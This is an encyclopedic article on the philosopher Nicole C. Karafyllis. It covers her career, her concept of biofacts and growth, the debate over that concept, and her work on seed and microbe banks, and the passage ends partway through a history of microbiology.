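# Nicole C. Karafyllis: philosopher of technology and life

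## How did Karafyllis come from biology to a chair of philosophy?

Nicole C. Karafyllis, born in 1970 in Lüdinghausen in Westphalia, is a German philosopher and biologist. Since 2010 she has been professor of philosophy at the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Lower Saxony, where she works on the philosophy of science, technology and nature. Her best-known idea is the biofact, an entity that lives and grows but that people have deliberately brought about or altered by technical means.

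Karafyllis moved from biology to philosophy gradually. She studied both subjects together, took a doctorate in the natural sciences at a centre for ethics, and spent ten years in Frankfurt, where she had ties to an engineer who had become a philosopher of technology. She gained the qualification that formally made her a philosopher in the German university system only near the end of that decade.

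### Two subjects from the start

She began her studies at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in 1989. Her profile on TU Braunschweig's website, *Prof. Dr. Nicole C. Karafyllis*, also lists Tübingen and Frankfurt, without dates. *Karafyllis, Nicole Christine* (2015), an entry in the Niedersächsische Bibliographie, the regional bibliography of Lower Saxony, lists all three cities for 1989 to 1994. The short CV attached to her conference abstract *Provokation als Methode der biotechnischen Evolution* (Karafyllis, 2010) lists only Erlangen for those years and calls the course a double degree. The CV is probably more exact about the first degree, since Erlangen awarded it and she went to Tübingen and Frankfurt next. She also spent part of 1992 as a visiting student at the University of Stirling in Scotland.

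Karafyllis's 1994 degree in biology and philosophy was a Diplom, the standard qualification in the sciences and engineering before German universities adopted bachelor's and master's degrees. TU Braunschweig equates it with a Master of Science. Philosophy students at the time usually earned a Magister, the humanities counterpart. Her first qualification was therefore a science degree in which philosophy was an equal part of the training.

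In 1997 she went to Ain Shams University in Cairo, as a visiting student according to TU Braunschweig and for a research stay according to Niedersächsische Bibliographie. For a doctoral candidate, these can be the same thing. The visit is the earliest sign in her career of an interest in the Arab world, which TU Braunschweig now lists among her research areas under intercultural philosophy.

Karafyllis earned her doctorate at the University of Tübingen, writing her dissertation at its International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW), where scholars from different faculties work on moral questions that arise within the sciences. The dissertation was a technology assessment, a study of a technology's likely consequences and of the values by which to judge them. It dealt with renewable raw materials (plants that farmers grow for industry and fuel) and with the rival ideals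 of growth and sustainability. Despite its philosophical content, it earned her a science degree. Her title in the Lower Saxon entry is Dr. rer. nat. (*doctor rerum naturalium*), which German universities confer in the natural sciences, rather than the Dr. phil. they normally confer in philosophy.

The only real conflict between the sources is the date of this doctorate. Niedersächsische Bibliographie gives 1995, while TU Braunschweig and the 2010 CV give 1999. The later date is almost certainly right. A doctorate in 1995 would have followed the Diplom by about a year, which is very quick for a German science degree, and would be hard to reconcile with her being a visiting student in Cairo two years later. The dissertation was also published as a book in 2000. German candidates must publish their dissertations to complete the degree, and they usually do so soon after the examination.

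### Frankfurt, Ropohl and the Habilitation

Karafyllis moved to the Goethe University in Frankfurt in 1998, a year before she finished her doctorate, and was based there until 2008. Her German titles were *wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiterin*, a salaried research associate, and then postdoctoral researcher; TU Braunschweig's English version gives them as "Post-Doc and later Assistant Professor". German assistants of the period held fixed-term posts, typically under a professor, and used the years to prepare for the next examination. An American reader could mistake such a post for the start of a permanent career, but assistants who did not then win a professorship, usually at another university, had few other academic prospects.

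During these years Karafyllis stood in for the chair of Günter Ropohl, according to her 2010 CV. A stand-in (*Lehrstuhlvertretung*) takes over a professor's teaching and other duties while the post is vacant or its holder is away. Ropohl had trained as an engineer and made his name in philosophy with a systems theory of technology, which treats machines and the people who make and use them as parts of one system. In 2004 Karafyllis co-edited his Festschrift, a volume of essays in his honour.

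Frankfurt shaped Karafyllis's philosophy by putting her among people who asked what technology is, and she brought living things into that question. With a biology degree and a doctorate from an ethics centre, she might easily have settled in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. Her first edited volume on biofacts appeared in 2003, in the middle of her decade in Frankfurt.

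She completed her Habilitation, the traditional qualification for a full professorship in German-speaking countries, at the University of Stuttgart in 2006. A candidate who already has a doctorate submits a second, larger body of research, usually a book-length thesis, for a faculty to examine. Those who pass receive the *venia legendi*, the right to teach a named subject independently at university level. TU Braunschweig explains the Habilitation to foreign readers as a "2nd PhD", which conveys the work involved but not the legal qualification in a particular discipline. She qualified in philosophy with a phenomenology of growth, a study of how growth appears in experience and how philosophers and scientists have understood it.

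Karafyllis crossed from biology to philosophy with her Habilitation in 2006, which allowed her to apply for chairs of philosophy on the same terms as anyone else. Until then her highest degree was in science, and a philosophy department could have treated her as a biologist with philosophical interests. Her full academic title in the Lower Saxon entry, "Prof. Dr. rer. nat. phil. habil.", lists her doctorate in the natural sciences first and then her Habilitation in philosophy.

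### Vienna, Al Ain, Braunschweig

The Habilitation confers a right to teach but not a job. Karafyllis first went to the University of Vienna as visiting professor for applied philosophy of science in 2007. In 2008 she took up her first full professorship, at the United Arab Emirates University in Al Ain, an inland city near the border with Oman. TU Braunschweig gives the location as "Abu Dhabi", which is correct for the emirate but not the capital city. She stayed until June 2010 and later wrote about higher education in the Gulf states.

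In August 2010 she took over the chair at Braunschweig. On 16 September she spoke at a conference on "Life 3.0" and the future of evolution at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences. Her subject was the method she calls provocation, by which technicians use an organism's own growth to shape it. She had been a visiting professor in Vienna in 2007, and on 1 October 2010 she returned to the city as a Senior Fellow at the ifk, a research centre for cultural studies. Its register of fellows lists her there until 31 January 2011.

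The Braunschweig post is a W3 professorship in philosophy with an emphasis on science and technology. W3 is the highest of Germany's three pay grades for professors, and universities generally attach it to a chair with its own staff. The lowest grade, W1, is for junior professors on fixed terms.

Her predecessor was Gerhard Vollmer, who holds doctorates in both physics and philosophy. He is known for evolutionary epistemology, the theory that human perception and reasoning fit the world fairly well because natural selection shaped them. Karafyllis also trained in science, and biology is near the centre of her work too, but she asks what becomes of living things once people start to engineer them.

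English accounts of her career can confuse two positions at Braunschweig, because "chair" translates both. She has held the first, a permanent professorship (*Lehrstuhl*), continuously since August 2010. The second is head of the Institute of Philosophy, an administrative role that the professors take in turn, so a change of head does not imply a change in who holds which professorship. She was head when she arrived, and TU Braunschweig marks the role as "rotating" in her CV. The university repeats the point in a note on the institute's staff list, which also includes a second professor, Hans-Christoph Schmidt am Busch, who works on political and social philosophy.

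As of August 2026 the university still listed her as full professor. Much of her profile dates from 2022 and 2023, so it is weak evidence on its own. But *Yaoli Du*, TU Braunschweig's profile of a researcher on her staff, has entries as late as September 2025 and also lists Karafyllis as head of the unit. There is no sign that Karafyllis has moved or taken a new role since.

### Research and colleagues at Braunschweig

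The appointment gave her the means to run projects with other institutions. From 2011 to 2014 she worked with the Braunschweig engineer Heinz Duddeck and the Stuttgart sociologist Ortwin Renn on an international study of science education and technological literacy at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy. Two projects on biofacts and living collections followed, one with colleagues in Munich from 2015 to 2017 and one on microbes from 2018 to 2021. She also wrote a biography of Willy Moog, who founded her institute.

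In 2013/14 she was in Mexico City for a research stay. Only Niedersächsische Bibliographie records it, but her publications support this. In 2015 she contributed a chapter in Spanish, on biofacts in art, to a volume from the National Autonomous University of Mexico. In 2022 she and the volume's editor, the philosopher María Antonia González Valerio, published a collection of writings on technology by the Spanish-Mexican philosopher José Gaos.

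A German chair normally comes with posts for younger researchers, who teach part of the curriculum and pursue their own work. Tobias Endres joined Karafyllis's unit as a lecturer and postdoctoral researcher in 2018, the year he defended his doctorate at the Technische Universität Berlin. His main subject is Ernst Cassirer (1874–1945), who held that people grasp the world through symbolic forms such as language, myth and science. Endres wrote his dissertation on Cassirer's account of perception.

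Endres (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists courses close to Karafyllis's interests: an introduction to the philosophy of life, the German current that starts from life as people live it; two courses on the French philosopher Henri Bergson; and one on Cassirer's essay about form and technology. The two have also worked together. In May 2022 he spoke in a lecture series that Karafyllis organised on dilemmas, aporias and paradoxes, and in the same year he worked for a joint research project on the dilemmas of sustainability, in its module on the philosophy of science. He then received a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation to work at the École normale supérieure in Paris from 2024 to 2026.

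Yaoli Du joined in April 2024, also as a lecturer and postdoctoral researcher. Du specialises in the philosophy of mind, language, information and artificial intelligence, a field that had not been prominent in the unit before. After a first degree at Renmin University in China, Du took a master's at Leipzig, worked for a few months in the computer science department there, and defended a doctorate in October 2024. In the dissertation, Du examines how to understand the intersubjectivity of artificial agents built on semantic technologies, which encode the meaning of data so that a machine can process it. Intersubjectivity here means roughly the agents' place in the shared understanding that people rely on when they deal with one another.

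Du's talks since then have stayed close to this problem. In September 2024, at the German philosophy congress in Münster, Du spoke about how artificial intelligence enters "the space of reasons", the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's phrase for the practice of justifying what one says and asking others to do the same. A year later, Du gave a talk in Düsseldorf titled "Alignment as Norm-setting". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system act on the aims and values that people intend for it. The two postdocs share an interest in Sellars, as Endres has published an article on Cassirer's influence on Sellars.

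## What is a biofact, and why does growth matter to it?

Western philosophers have long distinguished things that grow on their own from things that people make. In the classic version, from the *Physics*, Aristotle says that a natural thing has the source of its movement and change within it, while a bed or a cloak is made by a craftsman. He adds that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would become wood, not another bed.

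Modern crop plants fit neither side of this division. Breeders cross two inbred lines of maize to produce a hybrid for its yield, so the plant is a product much as a bed is. Technicians can clone a potato from a scrap of tissue or give it a gene from another species. Yet both plants still grow roots and leaves, which a bed cannot do. Karafyllis calls such things biofacts, a word that combines the Greek *bios* (life) with "artifact".

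### From industrial crops to a theory of growth

Karafyllis came to the idea of the biofact by studying industrial crops in her dissertation, published in 2000 as *Nachwachsende Rohstoffe* ("Renewable Raw Materials"). It won the Technische Universität Berlin's Franzke Prize for technology and responsibility the next year. *Nachwachsend* literally means "growing back". An energy crop counts as renewable because it grows back, and breeders also want to increase that growth.

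Karafyllis was using the word "biofact" by 2001, in *Biologisch, natürlich, nachhaltig* ("Biological, Natural, Sustainable"), a book about how people approach nature in the 21st century. In *Renewable resources and the idea of nature* (2003), she compared the ideas of nature behind sustainability and biotechnology. She argued that advocates of sustainability think in endless cycles, while biotechnologists look for ways to optimise. The two could work together, though in Europe only within a narrow range of public acceptance. How plausible people find biotechnology as a route to sustainability depends on how large a part they expect nature itself to play in reaching the best state. She also distinguished "renewable" from "regenerative" biofuels and traced the difference to a tension between the natural and the sustainable.

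*Biofakte* (2003), a volume Karafyllis edited, made the term "biofact" known. Its subtitle translates as "An Essay on the Human Being between Artifact and Living Being". Her Habilitation thesis on growth, three years later, also covered the scientific history of "productive life between nature and technology".

### What counts as a biofact

The most exact definition comes from a later text that Karafyllis wrote with the historian of technology Karin Zachmann. *Pflanzliche Biofakte* (Zachmann and Karafyllis, 2017) defines biofacts as entities that exist through purposive action, as artifacts do, but can nevertheless grow. Both conditions are necessary, so neither a plough, which cannot grow, nor a wild thistle, which does not exist through purposive action, is a biofact.

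They add that growth, the process by which a wild plant forms itself, has become a means of production in a biofact. They say that biofacts grow themselves, but no longer of themselves (*selbst, aber nicht mehr von selbst*). English blurs the contrast, because "by itself" can mean either. The maize plant does its own growing, since nobody can do it for the plant, but it does not grow of its own accord.

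Karafyllis used a looser definition in 2003, describing biofacts as "biotic artifacts" that live or have lived, according to *Nachdenken über ‚Natur‘* (Becher 2024), an essay on plants in genetic engineering and art. The later definition is better because a wooden table has lived, in a sense, but cannot grow.

According to Karafyllis, the word "biofact" first appeared in a 1940s article by Bruno M. Klein, an Austrian who studied protozoa (single-celled organisms). Klein used it for a visible, dead product that a living being produces while still alive, such as a shell. He was distinguishing the dead from the living, while Karafyllis distinguishes what grows from what people make. She therefore counts a cloned potato as a biofact, which Klein would not, and excludes a snail's shell. Archaeologists use the word differently, for plant and animal remains at a site.

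She also sorts organisms into five types: natural life forms, and unaltered, reshaped, genetically reproduced and genetically modified biofacts. Potatoes can be any of the five. A wild potato that nobody planted is a natural life form. If someone digs up its tubers and plants them in a garden, it becomes an unaltered biofact, because people now decide where and when it grows but haven't changed its form. Generations of selection for larger, less bitter tubers make it a reshaped biofact. One example is 'Linda', an old German variety that Karafyllis (2019), in *Zur Medialität der Samenbank*, mentions as a favourite at market stalls among shoppers who like variety. A laboratory that raises plantlets from a piece of Linda tissue is making genetically reproduced biofacts. The last type would include Amflora, a potato that BASF engineered to produce one kind of starch for industry.

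The potato also shows that the types are not a historical sequence. Karafyllis (2020) notes in *Biofacts, Bioprospecting, Biobanking* that potato seeds do not preserve a variety true to type. Growers therefore normally plant tubers, which grow into clones of the parent plant. Farmers were making genetic copies of potatoes in this way long before tissue laboratories existed. Whether an ordinary field of Linda potatoes belongs to the third type or the fourth depends on whether "genetically reproduced" refers to any genetic copying or only to copying in a laboratory.

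### The argument about growth

Her case against the old division rests on three premises:

1. Growth was the test for nature: what grows is natural, and what people make does not grow.
2. People can now start growth, steer it and hold it back for their own purposes.
3. Once the organism has grown, nobody can tell by looking at it that they did so.

From these it follows that growth no longer proves a thing to be natural.

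Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Zachmann and Karafyllis point out that breeders move their plants between hemispheres to follow the summer and fit more generations into a year. Growers used to protect a crop by keeping pathogens out of its surroundings. Now breeding and irradiation can make the plant itself resistant, so the protection grows with the plant.

Karafyllis relies on a German pun for the third premise. *Verwachsen* can describe a wound that has closed over or two things that have grown into one. She writes that the join between the natural and the technical in a biofact has grown over in this way. The premise holds for inspection by eye but not for every method, since a laboratory can often detect an inserted gene and breeders keep records.

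The conclusion is therefore about knowledge. A natural plant and a technical one may still differ even though people cannot tell them apart by their growth. The philosopher Gregor Schiemann relies on this difference in *Grenzen der Technisierung*. He argues that people can still clearly separate nature from technology in many areas, that Aristotle's contrast still serves for this, and that the limits it reveals matter for the lifeworld, the everyday world as people experience it. Schiemann could accept all three premises behind the conclusion and keep his distinction. The dispute is about how far everyday experience can still draw it. For example, shoppers who easily recognize a tomato as a plant product cannot tell without help whether it was bred with radiation.

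An Aristotelian might also object that a genetically modified potato is as natural as any other because its source of growth is still within it. Karafyllis partly agrees. In her 2019 essay, she argues that growing and living cannot be reduced to information, genes, systems or materials. She adds that the technical control of seeds is only partial and depends on natural conditions that technicians did not create.

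Karafyllis titled a 2007 chapter "Growth of Biofacts: the real thing or metaphor?". If growth is irreducible, a biofact's growth has to be real, because a technician who wants a plant has no substitute for it. People use metaphors when they describe the process as construction. Synthetic biologists, for example, call a stripped-down cell a "chassis", as if they were going to bolt parts onto it. Karafyllis observes that the word originally meant a seedbed, and that the language of car-making now obscures the interplay of seed and soil.

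### Provocation

If nobody can construct growth, engineers of living things must be doing something else. Karafyllis calls it provocation, the subject of her 2010 Berlin talk and a 2011 chapter. An engineer who builds a machine assembles parts to a plan, and the parts contribute nothing by themselves. Someone who makes a biofact starts with a living organism and changes it or its conditions so that its own growth produces the wanted result. Karafyllis offers provocation as an alternative to "design" and "construction", the usual terms for how artifacts come about.

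The Latin *provocare* means to call forth, and its use here probably echoes Martin Heidegger. In his 1953 lecture on technology, Heidegger held that modern technology challenges (*herausfordern*) nature to supply what people demand, turning it into a stock of resources. Karafyllis takes up this idea in 2019 and adds that challenging requires a counterpart that one can challenge.

Provocation can also fail because the counterpart does not respond, even when the technician does everything right. A builder's failures, by contrast, usually come from faults in the plan or the work. Growers can pollinate a flower by hand or bring in bees, but Karafyllis points out that pollination does not guarantee fertilisation. For the same reason, she finds the phrase "artificial fertilisation" misleading in human medicine. Doctors can bring egg and sperm together, but fertilisation may not follow, and health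 insurers have to argue about how many failed attempts they should pay for.

Some of the clearest cases come from artists who work with living material. Karafyllis wrote about them in a 2008 essay, "Endogenous Design of Biofacts", for *sk-interfaces*, a book on art and technology from Liverpool. "Endogenous" means arising from within, which fits the idea of a design that the organism carries out through its own development. Becher describes two such works. Between 2003 and 2008 Eduardo Kac isolated a gene from his own blood and had it put into a petunia, where it is active only in the red veins of the petals. The plant passes the gene on through its seeds. In 2016 Špela Petrič raised embryonic tissue of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, in an incubator and fed it steroids from her own urine, which changed how the embryos developed. Her work is the purer example of provocation, since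 she did not cut or insert any DNA but altered only what reached the cells and left the rest to their own development.

Becher also notes that both artists rely heavily on written explanations, because viewers cannot see where the organisms came from. Consumers cannot see where their food came from either, which is one reason opponents of genetic engineering worry about what reaches them.

### From plants to people

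The subtitle of *Biofakte* presents the book as being about human beings, although most of Karafyllis's examples are plants. She argues that the more people change living things by technical means, the more their understanding of themselves changes. People also grow, and if growth no longer marks something as natural, their own growth cannot reliably distinguish them from things people make. Jürgen Habermas had expressed a related worry in 2001, warning against giving up the distinction between what comes into being and what someone makes.

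Karafyllis's own account draws on botany. The title of Karafyllis (2003), *Zur Anthropologie der Biofakte*, presents *Plantamorphisierung*, the modelling of human life on plants, as the condition for making human life technical. She seems to have coined the word for this purpose. Gardeners have taken cuttings and made grafts since antiquity, and on her TU Braunschweig page she names cloning and transplantation as laboratory methods that came out of plant research. The vocabulary also came from work with plants, as when biologists "harvest" cells and surgeons "transplant" organs. On this view, people had to think of a body as something they could divide, store and regrow before they could treat it that way.

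The history of the words makes this plausible, but it is weak evidence that people have come to see themselves differently. A surgeon can speak of transplanting a kidney without thinking of the patient as a plant. Testing the thesis would require studying whether patients, or people conceived in a laboratory, do understand themselves differently. Zachmann and Karafyllis mention that sports scientists have applied the concept of a biofact to doping with undetectable substances or with ones the body itself produces. In such cases the athlete's muscle has really grown, but nobody can see how much of it is the athlete's own achievement.

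### The debate of 2006

The main public debate about the concept took place in *Erwägen Wissen Ethik* (EWE), a German journal that printed a long article together with critiques and the author's reply. EWE's contents list for 2006, *Jahrgang 17 (2006)*, shows 26 critiques of Karafyllis's article "Biofakte – Grundlagen, Probleme, Perspektiven" ("Foundations, Problems, Perspectives"). Philosophers wrote many of them, and several deal with law or medicine.

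Many of the titles are questions, but Nikos Psarros called his piece "Tertium non datur", the logician's phrase for "there is no third option", which looks like a rejection of any category between nature and technology. Andreas Woyke asked whether biofacts are made at all or are merely life under technological regulation. This is close to the Aristotelian objection, and it is serious because the definition requires biofacts to owe their existence to human action. That is easy to say of a transgenic petunia but harder to say of a pruned tree. Armin Grunwald asked whether the term was only catching up with developments that had already happened. Michael Anderheiden, writing on law, used the phrase "quality or genesis" to ask whether what a thing is like or how it came about should matter. Karafyllis's definition depends on genesis, so of two plants with identical genomes, one could be a biofact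 and the other not.

Kristian Köchy's three-page critique *Biofakte* (2006) focuses on growth. In the title, he asks whether biofacts are "growths" in the laboratory, putting the German word *Gewächse* in quotation marks. The word normally refers to plants, and the quotation marks suggest he doubts that it suits what biologists keep in dishes and tanks. A cell culture multiplies, but it has no root or shoot and will not mature into anything. If that is not growth in the sense Karafyllis needs, her concept fits fields and greenhouses much better than it fits biotechnology.

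Judging by its title, her reply, "Necessity, Possibilities and Limits of a Cultural Philosophy of Science", defended a whole way of doing philosophy of science, one that studies scientific objects as part of a culture with a history. In the later texts, Karafyllis answers Köchy's question more specifically. She argues that farming practices make the work of the biotechnical laboratory possible, and lists the cells that people "harvest", "fertilise" and "clone". This explains why biologists speak of growth in the laboratory, but the history of farming cannot show whether cells in a dish grow the way a plant does.

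The exchange did not end relations between Karafyllis and her critics. Two of them had asked about hybrids in their titles, and in 2016 she published an essay distinguishing biofacts from hybrids and chimeras in a volume on the concept of life that Köchy co-edited.

### Does the concept cover too much?

In the 2020 chapter, Karafyllis's main criterion for a biofact is human interference in a more or less autonomous process of growth. She says this interference began with agriculture. By this standard, almost everything alive on a farm is a biofact, as are the roses and clipped hedge in a garden. German already has a word for most of these plants, *Kulturpflanze* (cultivated plant), so one could fairly ask what "biofact" adds.

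The concept of a biofact does exclude some living things. The philosopher Siipi arranges living things by how far people have affected them, from deep-sea organisms, which people affect only indirectly and accidentally, such as through a changing climate, to transgenic laboratory animals, which result from long product development. The deep-sea organisms are not biofacts, because nobody acted on them for a purpose. A weed that has evolved resistance to a herbicide is not a biofact either, even though it would not exist without farming. The difficulty is with everything people grow on purpose, from the first wheat fields to Amflora.

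Karafyllis draws lines inside this range in several ways. One comes from the philosopher Georg Simmel, who wrote in 1908 that a gardener who cultivates a pear tree develops possibilities already dormant in it, whereas a shipbuilder who turns a trunk into a mast imposes a form from outside. Karafyllis calls this the first basic idea of the biofact concept. The second is that technical treatment now overlays cultivation and blurs Simmel's line between inside and outside, for example through genetic engineering. But she applies her formula about growth to both cultivation and technical treatment, so the cultivated pear tree is also a biofact.

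Visibility does not separate the cases either. Zachmann and Karafyllis say that the technical part stayed recognisable in traditional farming, with its field, plant and plough, but no longer is in modern biofacts. This is true of the plough but less so of the plant, since, as Becher remarks, conventional breeding is just as invisible in the result. Becher also reports Hans Werner Ingensiep's distinction, in the 2003 volume, between "classical" biofacts such as grafted plants, which are one-off individuals, and "modern" transgenic ones, which can give rise to new kinds of reproducing plants. This distinction works for grafts, but ancient wheat also passed its changes on to its offspring.

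Control is the better dividing line. Zachmann and Karafyllis write that intervention took on a new quality in the 20th century, when it became larger in scale, more systematic and deeper. They draw on Christoph Hubig, a philosopher of technology, who holds that users of such techniques can no longer see or reshape the points at which they might intervene. Farmers who sow hybrid maize buy new seed every year because the next generation comes up uneven and yields less. In Ghana, promoters praised nuclear technology to cocoa farmers as salvation from a plant virus, although the farmers could not use it themselves. The concept of a biofact is useful here because older words don't capture this loss of control. But the loss depends on the people as much as the plants, since the breeder who holds the maize's parent lines has lost no control.

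Other philosophers have drawn the boundary elsewhere. Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, puts the decisive break at organisms whose genomes scientists build from scratch, because these do not descend with modification from earlier ones. That boundary is much sharper, but most of what interests Karafyllis, including bred maize and cloned potatoes, falls on the same side as earlier organisms. Heynkes, in *Natürliche Artefakte*, denies any fundamental difference between natural things and artifacts, since artifacts consist of natural parts and can join in natural processes such as reproduction and evolution. On that view, a third category for biofacts would be unnecessary.

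The term "biofact" is too broad to be very useful for classification. It is more useful as a guide to research, and Zachmann and Karafyllis urge historians and philosophers to look for the steps by which a living thing became technical. If we call a potato a biofact, we learn little more than that it is a crop. It is more informative to say which of the five types it belongs to, who changed it, and whether the person growing it could change it again.

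## How has she applied the concept to collections, computing and robots?

Seed banks keep old plant varieties, many of which have disappeared from the fields, so that breeders can cross them with new ones. The seeds are useful to breeders only if they can still grow. Karafyllis has worked on seed banks since 2015, and later also on microbe banks. She calls both living collections (*Lebendsammlungen*), in contrast to the dead collections of museums, libraries and archives.

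### An artificial winter

Farmers have always kept part of the harvest through the winter to sow in spring. In her 2019 essay, Karafyllis describes the seed bank as a way of stretching that winter to decades or centuries. Staff dry the seeds, pack them in jars, cans or foil bags, and store them at about −18 °C so they do not germinate. For potatoes, whose seeds do not preserve the variety, technicians freeze small pieces of tissue in liquid nitrogen.

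Frozen seeds still age, so seed bank staff have to sow them from time to time and harvest new ones. At Gatersleben, the site of Germany's national gene bank, they use isolation greenhouses to keep out foreign pollen. They raise bees there in cut-open drink cartons to pollinate the plants, and seed banks usually kill the bees afterwards.

Around 2000, seed banks worldwide held some six million samples, about a third of them cereals. Their aim is to collect as many traits as possible that a breeder could combine, rather than one typical specimen of each species, so a cereal collection includes old local varieties and the wild grasses from which people first bred the crop. Gatersleben's core collection of barley has about 3,000 varieties. Researchers used it to help sequence the barley genome, which lets breeders find useful variants of a gene faster.

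### How a stored seed becomes a biofact

Karafyllis and Lammers (2017), in *Big Data in kleinen Dosen* ("Big Data in Small Cans"), tell the history of West Germany's national gene bank, which was in Braunschweig from 1970 until its formal end in 2006. They argue that collecting seeds as a stock is the first step in turning plants into biofacts, because the bank holds back natural processes, including the evolution that would continue in a field. Their argument does not rest on the possibility that a company might later patent or engineer the genes. They call the frozen seeds "unliving" rather than undead because, unlike the undead, the seeds can die, though they may not grow yet.

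This stretches the requirement that a biofact exist through purposive action. A bred barley variety meets it easily. But if a collector picks seed from a wild grass, human purpose explains only why the seed still exists 30 years later, not how it came into being. The argument works better once staff have sown the sample and harvested new seeds, since those exist only because somebody wanted them.

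Storage also changes the seeds. Their metabolism continues slowly in the cold, and plants in the open can pick up genes from their neighbours. Samples of the same variety, held under the same label in two banks, may therefore come to differ. Karafyllis and Lammers point out that a bank cannot safely discard its duplicates the way a library can discard a second copy of a book.

In 2017 they wrote that a theory of living collections was still missing. The next year Karafyllis edited *Theorien der Lebendsammlung* (2018), a 458-page volume on plants, microbes and animals as biofacts in gene banks. Her own chapter, nearly 100 pages long, presents the seed bank as the model for such a theory and draws on Heidegger's idea of nature as a stock (*Bestand*). In the 2019 essay, she explains that seeds in a stock are means to purposes that need not be decided yet. Old barley, for example, can be both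 cultural heritage and a source of genes for a future crop.

She takes the seed as the model because it is a living unit that can reproduce. In this broad sense, "seed" also covers a dividing microbe or a stem cell. Karafyllis and Lammers prefer the older term "seed bank" to "gene bank" because these institutions mainly collect plants and seeds, and genes only secondarily.

Karafyllis also published a chapter on the ethics of seeds and seed banks in 2018, "Hey Plants, Let's Take a Walk on the Wild Side!" In it she analyses how a seed bank changes the relation between a seed's endurance and its persistence in a particular time and place. The 2019 essay draws on this chapter to distinguish a dormant seed's potential to become a plant at all from its potential to become a particular kind of plant. Seed producers try to improve both, but in her view their control is always partial.

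Zachmann and Karafyllis endorse the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's view on the moral status of such organisms. He argues that a biofact still pursues its own ends, so designing it as a tool does not justify exploiting it.

### What seed banks promise

Gene banks promise long-term storage, but the Braunschweig records show how hard that was to achieve. Under the 1973 guidelines, staff were supposed to grow new seed every 20 years, but they usually had to do it within ten, and sooner for many crops. They left out plants that were especially hard to store, such as cocoa, whose fatty seeds soon lose the ability to germinate. Seed scientists call such seeds "recalcitrant" and those that tolerate drying "orthodox". The first international technical standards for gene banks, published in 1994, covered only orthodox seeds.

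A lack of money caused some of these failures. In 1972 the Braunschweig bank had two scientific posts, while the institute at Gatersleben, then in East Germany, had 60 scientists. But funding does not explain why grapevines are hard to preserve in liquid nitrogen, or why a working method for potatoes took more than two decades to develop.

Banks also promise to protect biodiversity. Karafyllis takes up a criticism by the historian Tiago Saraiva, who argues that the large banks say they collect diversity but serve an agriculture that breeds for uniformity. Most of the world's fields are planted with a few highly bred varieties of crops such as maize, rice and wheat, and breeders use the banks to improve them. Industrial farming has thus helped cause the losses the banks insure against. Karafyllis calls this a paradox at best, and adds that explaining it as a structural necessity would take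 the politics out of it.

*Biofacts, Bioprospecting, Biobanking* is her "reality check" of these claims, based partly on interviews with experts. Bioprospecting is the search for organisms and genes that people can turn into products, and she describes seed banks as bottlenecks in it. She counts the cost of cooling, the digitisation of collections and the resistance of the plants among the banks' practical problems. She doubts that the banks can serve as a model for industrial agriculture that is now presented as sustainable.

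Despite this criticism, the banks are still needed. Karafyllis and Lammers acknowledge that in most cases the old variety no longer grows on any farm, so closing the bank would lose it altogether. But a bank can save a variety without saving the kind of farming that produced it. Much of the critical debate since the 1990s has been about who owns the genes. Karafyllis and Lammers object that this focus treats seeds as dead, patentable things and leaves out soil, land and the conflicts over them.

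### Maize and cocoa

Karafyllis did much of this research in a joint project on the language of biofacts, which the Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded. It ran from 2015 to 2017 with colleagues from Munich's two large universities. The researchers wanted to know how highly industrialised plants had changed physically and how the way people talked about them had changed. Karafyllis worked on the collections, while her Munich partners studied particular crops. A 2017 special issue of the journal *Technikgeschichte* ("History of Technology") brought the work together.

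Franziska Torma compared two hybrid maize varieties from divided Germany. West German breeders developed Hybridor with support from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. East German breeders developed Silomar with Soviet help. The breeders used the same method, and both plants descended partly from American maize, but their promoters associated them with different futures. West German advertisers sold hybrid maize as an all-purpose crop that suited both modern industrial farms and romantic ideas of small farms. The name Silomar referred to a single use, silage for the large farms of a socialist countryside.

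Torma's comparison is the project's best evidence that a biofact's meaning can vary independently of its biology. In another article, Zachmann and a co-author explain that Ghana's politicians stayed interested in nuclear research on cocoa for decades because it gave prestige to farming, which the politicians regarded as backward. But the irradiated cocoa never got from the laboratory to the open field.

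### Microbes in banks and books

Karafyllis next turned to microbes in the project MIKROBIB, which ran from 2018 to 2021 and was also funded by the research ministry. The project covered microbe banks, which keep microbes alive, usually freeze-dried in glass ampoules, and libraries, where microbes are present by accident in the paper and bindings of books.

In *Vorwärts nach klein* ("Forward to the Small"), Karafyllis (2021) asks what microbes in books can mean. She argues that a mouldy book, which librarians normally see as damaged, can also be a source of new knowledge, and that it widens the old idea of the world as something people can read. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1920–1996) traced the history of that idea in *Die Lesbarkeit der Welt* ("The Readability of the World", 1981), which gave the project part of its title.

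For the general public, the project produced a digital exhibition, *The Contaminated Library*, which opened in the German Digital Library in 2021. A book with the same title followed in 2022. Karafyllis edited it with Ulrich J. Schneider, Christoph Mackert and Jörg Overmann, a microbiologist at the national microbe bank in Braunschweig. TU Braunschweig dates the open-access English translation to September 2023.

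### Old questions, new techniques

Blumenberg also supplied the project's main theoretical idea, reoccupation (*Umbesetzung*), which he used to explain how one historical age gives way to another. He held that when people stop believing the answer to a question, the question remains and a new answer fills the vacant position. In his best-known example, the modern belief in progress replaced divine providence as an explanation of history as a whole.

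In *Re-Collecting Microbes with Hans Blumenberg’s Concept of »Reoccupation« (Umbesetzung)*, Waszynski and Karafyllis (2020) apply this to microbiology. The lasting questions here are what the basic unit of life is and how to draw life's family tree without fossils. Microbiologists have answered them first by isolating and cultivating microbes, then by sequencing them, and now by digitising and synthesising them.

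In 1958 the microbiologist Hans G. Schlegel collected a bottle of pond water containing purple sulfur bacteria near Halle in East Germany and took it to Göttingen in West Germany. His colleague Norbert Pfennig became the first to grow such bacteria in pure culture, free of other species. He replaced leaky glass stoppers with airtight screw caps, added vitamin B12 to the nutrient solution, and fed the bacteria by hand with the hydrogen sulfide they get through other organisms in nature. His bacteria became founding objects of the national microbe bank, now in Braunschweig.

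Pfennig had trained in California with Cornelis van Niel, who had found a general equation for photosynthesis:

2 H₂A + CO₂ + light → 2 A + CH₂O + H₂O

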